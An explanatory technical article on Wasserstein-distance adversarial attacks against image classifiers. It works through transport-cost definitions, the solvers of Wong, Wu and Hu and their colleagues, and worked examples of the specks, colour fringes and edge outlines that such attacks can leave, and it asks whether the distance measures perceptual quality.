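# Visible artefacts in Wasserstein adversarial images and how to measure their perceptual quality

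## Adversarial images, Wasserstein distance and perceptual quality

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person would still give it the original label. A Wasserstein attack produces such an image by moving small amounts of brightness from pixels to nearby pixels, with a limit on the total movement. This can leave artefacts, which are visible features that come from the attack rather than the scene, such as isolated specks or faint outlines around objects. Perceptual quality is how good or bad the image looks to a person. An attack can produce an image with high perceptual quality and still fail to fool the classifier, or the reverse.

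*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition, which includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary picture. Most work on image classifiers, however, considers only small changes to an existing picture, so it needs a definition of "small".

The usual measure of change is a pixel norm, which is computed from pixel differences alone. For example, if a row of three pixels with brightness (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, changes to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the largest single difference (ℓ∞) is 0.1 and the square root of the summed squared differences (ℓ2) is about 0.14. Neither norm depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would make the pictures unrecognisable without changing either norm.

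Attackers mostly search for adversarial images by projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is), then takes a step that raises the loss. If the resulting image is outside the allowed set, the attacker projects it back by replacing it with the closest image in the set, then repeats the process. Under an ℓ∞ limit, projection is trivial because the attacker only has to cut each pixel's change back to the limit, but under a Wasserstein limit it requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

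### Measuring change by transport

The Wasserstein distance treats the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel as a quantity of mass that can move. The distance between two images is the least total cost, mass times distance moved, of rearranging one into the other. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a limit on attacks. For an original image x and an altered image z with the same total mass, the definition is

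W(x, z) = min Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where the minimum runs over all tables Π of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to x and whose columns add up to z:

Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ and Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ

The table Π is the transport plan, and its entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j. The cost matrix C gives the cost of each move per unit of mass. Wong and colleagues set this cost to the Euclidean distance between the two pixels, which is √((a − c)² + (b − d)²) for a pixel in row a and column b and another in row c and column d. The cost is 0 for mass that stays in place, 1 for a move to the next pixel in the row, and about 1.41 for a move to a diagonal neighbour.

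For the three-pixel row above, the cheapest plan is easy to write down:

| From / to | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only the 0.1 off the diagonal moves, by one pixel, so the distance is 0.1. If the same 0.1 moves to the third pixel instead, the result is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Both pixel norms stay the same, but the distance doubles to 0.2.

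The budget ε is the largest Wasserstein distance the attack may use. When the total mass is 1, a budget of 0.1 allows the attack to move 10% of the mass by one pixel, 5% of it by two pixels, or any combination in which mass times distance adds up to 0.1. The budget limits only this total, so the movement can be spread thinly over the image or concentrated in one corner.

Wong and colleagues use a six-pixel image to show how Wasserstein distance differs from pixel norms. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a large change in ℓ∞ but a small one in Wasserstein distance, because all the mass moves only one pixel. Making every pixel greyer changes each value only a little, but the Wasserstein distance is large because mass from the left has to travel halfway across the image.

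A row of three white pixels and three black ones, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), shows the same reversal. Shifting it to (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives a largest pixel change of 1 and a transport cost, divided by total mass, of 1. Greying it fully to 0.5 everywhere gives a largest pixel change of 0.5 and a transport cost of 1.5. The ranking depends on how far the greying goes, since greying only to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a transport cost of 0.3, which is less than that of the shift. But per unit of ℓ∞ change, greying this row always has three times the transport cost of shifting it.

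Wasserstein distance was preferred because it suits distortions that pictures often undergo. Wong and colleagues list scaling, rotation, translation and distortion as manipulations that a Wasserstein limit naturally covers. A slight shift, for example, changes many pixel values but moves brightness only a short way. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, also justify the limit by the intuition, which they don't present as a finding, that people notice brightness less when it moves a short way than when the same amount moves a long way. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, write more cautiously that the distance matches human intuition about similarity "to some extent". Pixel norms fit human vision poorly, so improving on them is not hard, but the Wasserstein formula does not model human vision either.

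### The first attack and its two restrictions

Wong and colleagues tested Wasserstein attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. They ran projected gradient descent against a ResNet18 image classifier, starting with a budget of ε = 0.001 and repeatedly raising it by a factor of 1.17 until the classifier mislabelled the picture or the attack reached its step limit. The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.7% on unaltered pictures to 3% under attack at ε = 0.1. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, the attack needed a much larger budget, succeeding half the time at ε = 0.5 and 94% of the time at ε = 1.

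Shifting a whole image by one pixel, the example used to motivate the method, gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 for any image, as long as no mass falls off the edge. That is ten times the budget of 0.1 at which the CIFAR-10 classifier collapsed. The attack that made the method well known therefore could not have made this shift, and must have changed the images in some other way.

Later attacks needed an even smaller budget. The 2019 method projects only approximately, using entropic smoothing, an added term that makes the transport problem easier to solve and spreads mass more evenly over nearby pixels. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with an exact projection and cut the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at ε = 0.005, equivalent to moving half a percent of the mass by one pixel. With that budget, the older method left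 accuracy at 65.6%, even after they had tuned its smoothing to help it. The 2019 figures therefore describe one early attack, and they overstate the budget needed to fool such a classifier about twentyfold.

Both groups restrict the transport plan in two ways that the definition of the distance does not require. Mass may move only within a 5×5 window centred on its starting pixel and only within its own colour channel, so mass cannot move from red to blue.

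The window saves computation. A full plan for one 32×32 channel has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or just over a million, while a plan with 25 possible destinations for each pixel has at most 25,600. Wu and colleagues note that for 224×224 photographs with three channels, the full plan would have billions of entries and would not fit in the memory of most graphics processors. Images made under the restrictions still stay within the budget, because the true distance is the minimum transport cost over all plans, including the restricted ones, and so cannot exceed the cost of a restricted plan.

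The window limits which changes are possible, because no mass can travel more than two pixels along a row or column. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) point out that this caps any shift of the image at two pixels, however large the budget. The cap seems to matter little for fooling a classifier. When Wong and colleagues varied the window size on MNIST, windows larger than 3×3 all performed about alike. The 3×3 window made the attack noticeably weaker, especially against a model built to resist ℓ∞ changes, which kept 41% accuracy at the largest budget they tried.

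### Reading ε across papers

A budget of 0.1 can mean different things in different papers. Wong and colleagues first scale the image so that its total mass is 1. Wu and colleagues keep the original brightness values and allow a raw transport cost of up to ε times the image's total mass. These two conventions are equivalent, though.

Hu and colleagues divide each colour channel by its own total, compute a distance for each channel, and add the three distances. This can give a very different number from dividing by the total mass of the whole image. If an image has 60 units of red mass, 30 of green and 10 of blue, moving 5 units of the blue by one pixel gives a distance of 5/100, or 0.05, under the whole-image rule. The channel-wise rule gives 5/10, or 0.5, because the blue channel is so faint. If the channels are equally bright and the same fraction of each moves by one pixel, the channel-wise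 distance is three times the whole-image distance. The two rules give the same distance on greyscale images.

Their tables list ε multiplied by the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the column headed 100 stands for a budget of about 0.13. In that column, a model that Wong and colleagues had trained to withstand their own attack is 94% accurate against that attack and 39% accurate against the attack by Hu and colleagues.

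Papers also differ in how they measure the distance that mass moves. Wegel and colleagues scale greyscale images to total mass 1, as Wong and colleagues do, but they count steps along rows and columns, so a diagonal neighbour is 2 away instead of √2. Levine and Feizi use the same step-counting distance in their theory, and they divide their guarantees by √2 before comparing them with attacks that use straight-line distance, because the two distances never differ by more than that factor.

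"Wasserstein attack" can also mean shifting the distribution of a whole dataset, as in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025). Such an attack moves weight between entire images rather than brightness within one image.

### Five questions about an attacked image

"Imperceptible" can mean several things when applied to an adversarial image. Gilmer and colleagues separate some of these meanings by asking what an attacker needs. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can openly crop and distort the video, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and only need to follow the fight. An attacker who needs an input to pass as real has to avoid suspicion, but nobody will compare that input with an original. The alteration has to be impossible to see only in some cases. Judging Wasserstein attacks requires distinguishing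 five notions.

**Attack success** is measured by the classifier's errors, without anyone viewing the images. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong, so the 3% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a success rate of 97%.

**Detectability** is how reliably a person can tell that an image has been altered. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people noticed ℓ∞ perturbations of different sizes. Their viewers almost always missed the smallest ones and caught those of 4/255 and 8/255 (four and eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale) with some consistency. In a test reported in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw altered face photographs next to their originals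 and had to say which of the two was perturbed or answer "both images are the same". Detection rates from the two designs are not interchangeable, because viewers who also see the original can look for differences, while those who see only one image have to look for something odd in it.

**Fidelity** is how close an altered image looks to its original when a viewer can see both. Researchers often estimate it with formulas instead of viewers, and the formulas can disagree. In a comparison in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), images from the DiffAttack method are the closest to their originals by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations. They score 0.124, while the other attacks listed score 0.23 or more. The same images are the furthest from their originals by PSNR, a score based on squared pixel error.

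**Naturalness** is how plausible an altered image looks to someone who cannot see the original. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage on traffic signs. Thirty-two people rated how natural the signs looked, without knowing which method had produced each image, and the attack's ratings were close to those for real signs. Such damage may be obvious, so a sign can have low fidelity to the clean original and still look natural. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes in its comparison an attack, NatADiff, that generates a new picture from the class label instead of editing an original. A fidelity score for NatADiff compares two different pictures of the same kind of object, so it reveals almost nothing about whether the new one looks natural.

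**Preservation of the true label** means that a person would still name the image as before. This is part of the definition of an adversarial image, but most studies assume it from the size of the perturbation budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on MNIST. They altered digits within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, which others had used as a standard of robustness, and asked several people to label the results. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37% of the images altered by an algorithm and 88% of those the researchers altered by hand. One classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within this limit. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatic images and 12%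 of the handmade ones, because it kept the original label after the digit had changed.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove a result that applies to every distance between images, including Wasserstein distance. If a distance never placed an image with a different true label closer to the original than one with the same label, anyone could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself. Researchers should show the images to people to check whether a digit or a dog is still recognisable at a given ε.

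## Changes that a small Wasserstein budget allows

The definition of Wasserstein distance limits what an attacked image can look like, whatever the classifier or algorithm. The attack can only move mass, and each move uses budget equal to the mass times the distance. The usual implementations also move mass within each colour channel separately. These three constraints are enough to work out which artefacts are possible.

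### Artefacts by cause

A transport plan only moves brightness between pixels, and the 5×5 window limits each move to at most two rows and two columns. Darkening one pixel therefore always brightens another nearby, so the basic artefact of a Wasserstein attack is a dark mark near a bright one. An ℓ∞ attack, by contrast, could darken a whole patch of sky without brightening anything.

A black pixel has no mass, so its row in the transport plan is all zeros. It can gain brightness but not lose any, and if every pixel in the window around it is also black, it cannot change at all. On a handwritten digit, this keeps the attack close to the pen strokes. Wong and colleagues show an MNIST digit on which the Wasserstein perturbation follows the strokes while an ℓ∞ perturbation also alters the black background. On MNIST, the constraint alone forces much of this difference, because most of the background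 has no mass to move, though Wong and colleagues take it as a sign that Wasserstein perturbations reflect the content of the image. In photographs almost every pixel has some mass, so outlines there need another explanation, and entropic smoothing is one.

The definition does not limit how much a single pixel may change. Wong and colleagues found that this is a problem for provable defences, many of which start from the range of values that each pixel can take. That range becomes useless because even a small budget can move all of one pixel's mass to its neighbours, or the neighbours' mass to it. This also makes isolated specks possible. In an area of uniform brightness 0.5, a pixel turns white if 0.125 moves to it from each of its four neighbours, at a total transport cost of 0.5. The neighbours fade only to 0.375, so the result is a white dot with a faint dark ring.

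Published images show that some attacks concentrate their changes. Wu and colleagues describe the perturbations from their attacks as very sparse. They rescaled the perturbation images for display, so these show where the changes are but not how strong they look. In the CIFAR-10 examples from the first attack, by contrast, no pixel changed by more than 0.165 in total over its three channels. The German organisation appliedAI displays images from the attack by Hu and colleagues, some almost indistinguishable from the originals and others with "very noticeable perturbations".

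### A flat grey image at ε = 0.005

A greyscale image of 32×32 pixels, all with brightness 0.5, has a mass of 1,024 × 0.5 = 512. A budget of 0.005, which Wu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, allows 0.005 × 512 = 2.56 units of mass times distance.

Moving all the mass of one pixel to the pixel beside it uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 of the budget and leaves a black pixel next to a white one. The attack can do this in five separate places, which uses 2.5 and leaves 0.06. No plan that produces the same image uses less of the budget, because 2.5 units of mass have to move, all of it by at least one pixel. Ten pixels change by 0.5 each, about 16 times the 8/255 that viewers detected with some consistency in Redgrave and Czajka's study. This example was calculated, not tested on viewers, but black and white dots on plain grey are hard to miss if the pixels are large enough to see.

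The attack could also use the budget to shift brightness evenly to the right, with each pixel passing about 0.0026 to its right-hand neighbour. Each of the 32 rows has 31 such transfers, and the 992 transfers together use up the budget of 2.56. Pixels between the first and last columns gain as much as they lose, so they don't change. The first column darkens and the last one brightens by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 256-step brightness scale.

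A formula in Levine and Feizi gives the same two transport costs. For a single row of pixels, the cost is the sum of the net mass crossing each gap between neighbouring pixels. In the drift, a mass of 0.0026 crosses every gap, while in each black-and-white pair, 0.5 crosses one gap. The two changes look so different at nearly the same cost because the cost counts all the mass that flows, but a viewer can see a change only in pixels where the flow in differs from the flow out.

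A fixed budget allows more specks in a larger image. On a flat mid-grey image, a budget of ε lets the attack turn a fraction 2ε of the pixels fully black or white, which is 1% at ε = 0.005. In a 224×224 image, that is about 500 pixels, enough for a 22×22 checkerboard in one corner.

### Colour fringes

In a colour image, a mid-grey pixel has red, green and blue values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the attack moves 0.2 units of red from one such pixel to the next, the first becomes a dull blue-green (0.3, 0.5, 0.5) and the second a dusty pink (0.7, 0.5, 0.5). Moving all the red uses 0.5 units of the Wasserstein budget and makes the first pixel teal (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the second light red (1, 0.5, 0.5).

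A flat grey colour image of 32×32 pixels has three times the mass of the greyscale one, so its budget is 7.68. That is enough for 15 of the teal-and-red pairs, or for five black-and-white pairs, which use 1.5 each because all three channels have to move. Along the edge of a grey object on a black background, moving the red from the last grey pixels to the first black ones draws a teal line beside a dark red one, like badly aligned colour printing. These fringes are a deduction from the channel restriction, not an observation from published attacks.

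Fringes may be harder to see than specks, because people are less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) used this in an attack that displaces an image's colour information but keeps the brightness of every pixel fixed. They showed 77 people pairs of images and asked whether the second was the same as the first or a slightly distorted version. People answered "the same" for 77.5% of the colour-only attacks, 50.5% of attacks that displaced brightness as well, and 87.0% of identical pairs.

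The result does not apply directly to Wasserstein attacks, because moving red also changes brightness. The standard conversion to greyscale gives red a weight of about 0.30, green 0.59 and blue 0.11. With these weights, the brightness of the two pixels in the teal-and-red pair changes from 0.5 to 0.35 and 0.65. Moving green instead would change brightness about twice as much, and moving blue less than half as much, but the transport cost is the same for all three.

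### The cost of shifting an image by one pixel

Shifting a whole image by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, which is 200 times the budget of 0.005, if a black margin keeps anything from falling off the edge. The distance can't be smaller, because the shift moves the image's centre of mass by one pixel, and any transport plan that does this must move the mass at least one pixel on average.

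The Wasserstein distance of a shift can be smaller for photographs that fill the frame. In a 32×32 image with brightness 0.5 everywhere except for a central square of 16×16 pixels at 0.8, a one-pixel shift only has to move the extra 0.3 inside the square. This moves 256 × 0.3 = 76.8 of the image's 588.8 units of mass by one pixel, so the distance is 0.13, still 26 times the budget. The distance comes close to zero only for a nearly flat image, which a shift barely changes.

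People often miss a shift of this size. For *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) cut 256×256-pixel patches from 50 photographs and paired each with a copy shifted by zero to nine pixels. They told participants that there might be a shift, showed them pairs side by side and asked whether the two images were the same. They kept the answers of 30 people, 150 for each size of shift. People called the images the same in 93.3% of answers for unshifted pairs, 80.7% for a one-pixel shift and 56.0% for a two-pixel shift.

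A one-pixel shift is 0.4% of the width of a 256-pixel patch but 3% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. In the larger patch, 3% would be eight pixels, and people called only 18.0% of pairs shifted that far the same. A one-pixel shift in a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to the size of the patches is therefore probably easy to spot beside the original. The mismatch is clearest for larger photographs. In a mid-grey 256×256 greyscale image, ε = 0.005 allows about 650 pixels to turn black or white, while shifting a picture of that size with a black margin by one pixel is still 200 times over budget.

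### Is Wasserstein distance a perceptual measure?

Wu and colleagues call Wasserstein distance "a suitable metric for measuring image quality". Written out in full, the case for it as a natural perceptual measure goes roughly like this:

1. People tolerate small displacements of the things in a picture.
2. Pixel norms count such displacements as large changes.
3. Transport cost grows with the distance that brightness moves, so it counts small displacements as small.
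4. People notice a given amount of brightness less when it moves a short way than when it moves a long way.
5. Therefore, an image at a small Wasserstein distance from the original looks like the original.

Ghildyal and Liu support the first premise, at least for fine-grained images, and measurements by Hu and colleagues support the second and third. When they doubled the shift of MNIST digits from 10% to 20% of the image width, the average Wasserstein distance nearly doubled, from 2.2 to 4.2, while the ℓ2 distance rose only from 8.1 to 10.3. Once a thin stroke no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further barely changes a pixel norm, but the Wasserstein distance keeps growing because it measures displacement.

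Scaling, one of the usual examples, fits the third premise badly because it does not conserve mass, although Wong and colleagues include it among the changes that the distance naturally covers. A white shape on black that grows by 10% in height and width has 21% more mass, so the attack can enlarge the shape only by also dimming it.

The fourth premise, the intuition from Levine and Feizi, applies only to moves of equal amounts of brightness. The formula also trades amount against distance, so moving 0.5 by one pixel uses as much of the Wasserstein budget as moving 0.05 by ten pixels. On flat grey, the first move gives a black dot beside a white one, and the second gives two dots that differ from their surroundings by 13 steps out of 256. The premise does not justify treating these changes as equally visible.

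The strongest argument for the conclusion is that eyesight is limited. From far enough away, neighbouring pixels blur together, so a black dot and a white dot side by side look grey. Suppose the eye replaces each point of the image with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the weights change by at most L per pixel of distance. Moving mass m over a distance d then changes any of these averages by at most L × m × d, so no point of the blurred image can change by more than L times the total transport cost. If the weights fall evenly to zero over four pixels, L is about 0.015. Using the whole budget of 2.56 on the 32×32 grey image would then change any point of the blurred version by at most 0.04, or about ten steps out of 256.

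This guarantee depends on the viewer's eye blurring the image over four pixels, which does not happen when the viewer sits close or zooms in. It also weakens as the image grows, because the budget is a share of the total mass and the attack can use all of it in one place. For a flat grey 256×256 image, ε = 0.005 allows about 164 units of transport. The bound on the blurred image then rises to 2.4, which is too high to limit anything on a scale from 0 to 1.

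Without heavy blurring, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The premises support only the claim that small displacements have a small transport cost relative to larger ones. The conclusion requires the converse, that every change with a small transport cost looks like a small displacement, and the five black-and-white pairs show that this is false.

### Natural distortions move mass smoothly

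Hu and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein budget does not require the brightness of neighbouring pixels to move together or in any regular pattern. In a shift or a rotation, neighbouring brightness moves in nearly the same way, and in a blur it spreads outwards evenly. Lens distortion and refraction are similarly smooth. An attack within the budget, however, may move one pixel's brightness to the left, move the next one's to the right, and leave the rest alone.

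They tested whether resistance to Wasserstein attacks carries over to natural distortions. They trained classifiers on images from their own attack, then compared them with ordinary classifiers on shifted, rotated and blurred pictures. The table gives each distortion's average Wasserstein distance and the percentage accuracy of the ordinary and the Wasserstein-trained classifier. Shifts are given as a percentage of the image width. Blurs are Gaussian, with the filter width in pixels.

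| Distortion | MNIST distance | Ordinary | Trained | CIFAR-10 distance | Ordinary | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift, 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
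| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

The distortion with the smallest Wasserstein distance, a three-pixel blur of an MNIST digit, has a distance of 0.3, which is 60 times a budget of 0.005. The distances for the MNIST shifts are about a quarter smaller than the calculation for black margins predicts. For example, a 5% shift is 1.4 pixels but has a distance of 1.0. Rounding to whole pixels may explain part of the gap.

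The trained classifiers do worse than the ordinary ones in most rows. Hu and colleagues count blur on CIFAR-10 as the only case where the training helps, and the gain there is large, from 35.1% to 69.5% for the mildest blur. But their figures also show a gain of 6.5 points for the 20° rotation on CIFAR-10. Part of the trained classifiers' deficit comes from their lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Relative to its accuracy on those pictures, the trained CIFAR-10 classifier loses less accuracy under every rotation than the ordinary one does, while the trained MNIST classifier loses more.

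One explanation from Hu and colleagues is that the training does not protect against large enough budgets. At a budget of about 1, their attack cuts the trained MNIST classifier's accuracy to 14%. The 5% shift has the same average distance but leaves accuracy at 91.2%, so distance alone is a very poor predictor of how a change affects the classifier.

They expect that defences against larger budgets would also resist natural distortions. This is right in principle, because a large enough budget includes those distortions, but it also includes many other changes. Turning the entire flat grey image into a checkerboard of black and white pixels takes ε = 0.5, half the budget needed to shift a picture with a black margin by one pixel.

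The alternative they suggest is to keep the budget and add a smoothness constraint. One candidate is a limit on the variance of the movement. For an image with total mass 1, where dᵢⱼ is the displacement from pixel i to pixel j as a vector, this is

V = Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ |dᵢⱼ|² − |Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ|²

If the whole image shifts by one pixel, both terms are 1 and V is 0. The constraint is not convex, so a mixture of two permitted plans can break the limit. For example, a left shift and a right shift both have V = 0, but their equal mixture, which sends half of every pixel's mass each way, has V = 1. The existing projection methods rely on convexity, so Hu and colleagues could not easily add this constraint to them.

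The variance also seems to measure the wrong thing. For the five black-and-white pairs, V is only about 0.005, because more than 99% of the mass stays where it is. Rotating a 32×32 image by 5° gives V of about 1.3, if the image's brightness is spread evenly over the frame and every pixel's mass turns with it. A limit on V high enough to allow this rotation would also allow the specks. The specks and the rotation differ in how abruptly the movement changes from one pixel to the next, which V does not capture because it does not compare neighbouring pixels.

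Some warping attacks do compare the displacements of neighbouring pixels. They give each pixel a displacement and build the new image by copying values from the displaced positions. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) penalises differences between neighbouring displacements. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) turns a penalty of this kind into a fixed budget and likens it to Wasserstein distance. The two are only loosely alike, since shifting a whole image with a black margin by ten pixels gives a smoothness penalty of zero but a Wasserstein distance of 10. The penalty is also hard to apply to a transport plan, because a pixel can split its mass among 25 destinations and so has no single displacement.

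The second proposal from Hu and colleagues is simpler. Before each step, the attack would blur the gradient (the map of how each pixel affects the classifier's loss) so that the attack pushes neighbouring pixels in similar directions. They call this ad hoc, and leave open how closely the resulting changes would resemble shifts, rotations and blurs. The 5×5 window would also hinder both proposals, because it caps shifts at two pixels.

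Smoothness also makes an attack weaker. *ADef* (2018) smooths the displacements in its warping attack with a Gaussian filter. As the filter was widened in steps from zero to eight pixels, the attack needed steadily larger distortions to fool an ImageNet classifier and succeeded less often. Smooth changes can still be visible. In the test by Aydin and colleagues, people judged images from the attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* "the same" only 50.5% of the time, although that attack already has a smoothness penalty.

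## Edge outlines and isolated specks: the effect of entropic smoothing

A small Wasserstein budget allows both isolated specks and changes too faint to see. The solver, the algorithm that turns the classifier's gradient into an altered image, partly determines which of these an attack produces. Wong and colleagues published perturbations that follow the shapes of objects. Wu and colleagues attacked the same networks with other solvers, and their perturbations changed only a few scattered pixels. Most of the difference seems to come from entropic smoothing.

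### Three ways to turn a gradient into an image

Projected Sinkhorn, the solver of Wong and colleagues, takes its gradient step on the image. It makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient there. The resulting image w is usually over budget, so the solver looks for a nearby image z within the budget by minimising

½ Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)² + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

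over all transport plans Π that turn the original x into z at a cost of at most ε. An exact projection would minimise the squared distance alone. The other term is the entropic smoothing, and γ sets its strength. For a pixel of mass 1, this sum is 0 if all the mass goes to one place and −1.61 if it spreads equally over five places, so minimising it favours even spreading.

The solver finds the minimum by repeating three corrections. It rescales the rows of the transport plan to sum to x, rescales the columns to sum to z, and adjusts a penalty on distance until the plan is within the Wasserstein limit. On CIFAR-10 this usually takes 30 to 40 rounds.

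Dual projection, from Wu and colleagues, takes the gradient step on the transport plan instead. It works as follows:

1. Add to each entry Πᵢⱼ the step size times the gradient at the destination pixel j.
2. Subtract λCᵢⱼ from each entry, where C is the cost matrix and λ is a price on distance.
3. In each row, subtract one common amount from every entry and set negative entries to zero, choosing the amount so that the row adds up to xᵢ again.
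4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different values of λ, halving the range each time, until the total cost matches the budget. If the plan is already within the budget, λ is zero.

The search for λ takes about 15 bisection steps. This projection is exact and has no smoothing term. Setting entries to zero keeps the plan sparse, since a pixel sends mass only to destinations where the gain outweighs the penalty for moving it.

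Their other solver uses the Frank-Wolfe method. In round t, it finds the plan within the budget that would raise the loss most if the gradient stayed constant, then mixes this plan into the current one with weight 2/(t + 1). A mixture of plans within the budget is also within the budget, so the method needs no projection.

Choosing a multiplier λ and sending all of each pixel i's mass to the destination j with the lowest sᵢⱼ = λCᵢⱼ − gⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at pixel j, doesn't always give the best plan. Wu and colleagues show this with a two-pixel example. The left pixel has mass 1, the right one is black, the budget is 0.5, and moving all the mass to the right would raise the loss by 2. The best plan moves half of it. At the correct λ, which is 2, sᵢⱼ is the same for staying and moving, so the rule doesn't determine how much to move. A tiny rounding error could send all the mass to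 the right, which would use twice the budget.

They solve this by adding entropic smoothing to the linear problem, which becomes

minimise −Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ gⱼ + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

under the same limits on row sums and cost. The solution splits each pixel's mass by a softmin rule:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ · exp(−sᵢⱼ/γ) / Σₖ exp(−sᵢₖ/γ)

Nearly all the mass goes to the destinations with the lowest net cost when γ is small, but it spreads out as γ grows because differences in net cost matter less.

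### The softmin rule on three pixels

Take the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the first section, with a budget of 0.1. Suppose the gradient is (0, 1, 0.5), so that brightening the middle pixel raises the loss most. The results of one linear step are:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Low smoothing, γ = 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| High smoothing, γ = 10 | 0.477 | 0.317 | 0.206 |

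At γ = 0.001, the multiplier that meets the transport budget is λ = 1.0014. For mass in the first pixel, the net cost is 0 for staying, 0.0014 for moving to the middle and about 1.5 for moving to the far end. The weights, exp(−net cost/γ), are 1, 0.25 and practically 0, so a fifth of the pixel's mass, or 0.1, moves to the middle. Moving mass from the third pixel to the middle would gain only 0.5 per unit, which is less than λ, so all of its mass stays.

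At γ = 10, the transport penalty rises to about 25.6 and the weights for the first pixel become 1, 0.086 and 0.006. That pixel now sends only 0.039 to the middle pixel, which the attack should brighten but which also loses 0.038 to its two neighbours. The predicted rise in the loss is about a fifth of what it was with low smoothing.

Both plans have a transport cost of exactly 0.1, but they produce images at different distances from the original. With high smoothing, the first pixel sends 0.039 to the middle and gets 0.018 back, and these movements largely cancel. The lowest-cost plan would move only the difference, at a transport cost of 0.029, so more than two thirds of the budget has no effect on the image.

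If the gradient stays the same, exact dual projection converges to the low-smoothing answer without any smoothing. With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel has sent 0.05 to the middle pixel after one step, and the third has sent 0.025. After three steps the amounts are 0.0875 and 0.0125, and with more steps they approach 0.1 and 0.

### Where the outlines come from

Wong and colleagues saw the shapes on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and considered them a property of the Wasserstein attack, but Wu and colleagues argue that heavy entropic smoothing causes them.

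Their best evidence comes from varying γ within one solver. With γ = 0.001, the Frank-Wolfe attack produced very sparse perturbations, as exact projection did. When they raised γ in steps with the same solver and budget, the shapes eventually appeared. The comparison images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet all show this, with γ as high as 10 on the first two. However, the evidence is visual, and they do not count the changed pixels or measure how closely the perturbations follow edges.

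They explain that smoothing makes each pixel spread its mass evenly over its neighbours. In a flat region, each pixel receives as much as it sends, so nothing changes. At an edge, the bright pixels send more than they receive, so mass flows from the bright side to the dark side.

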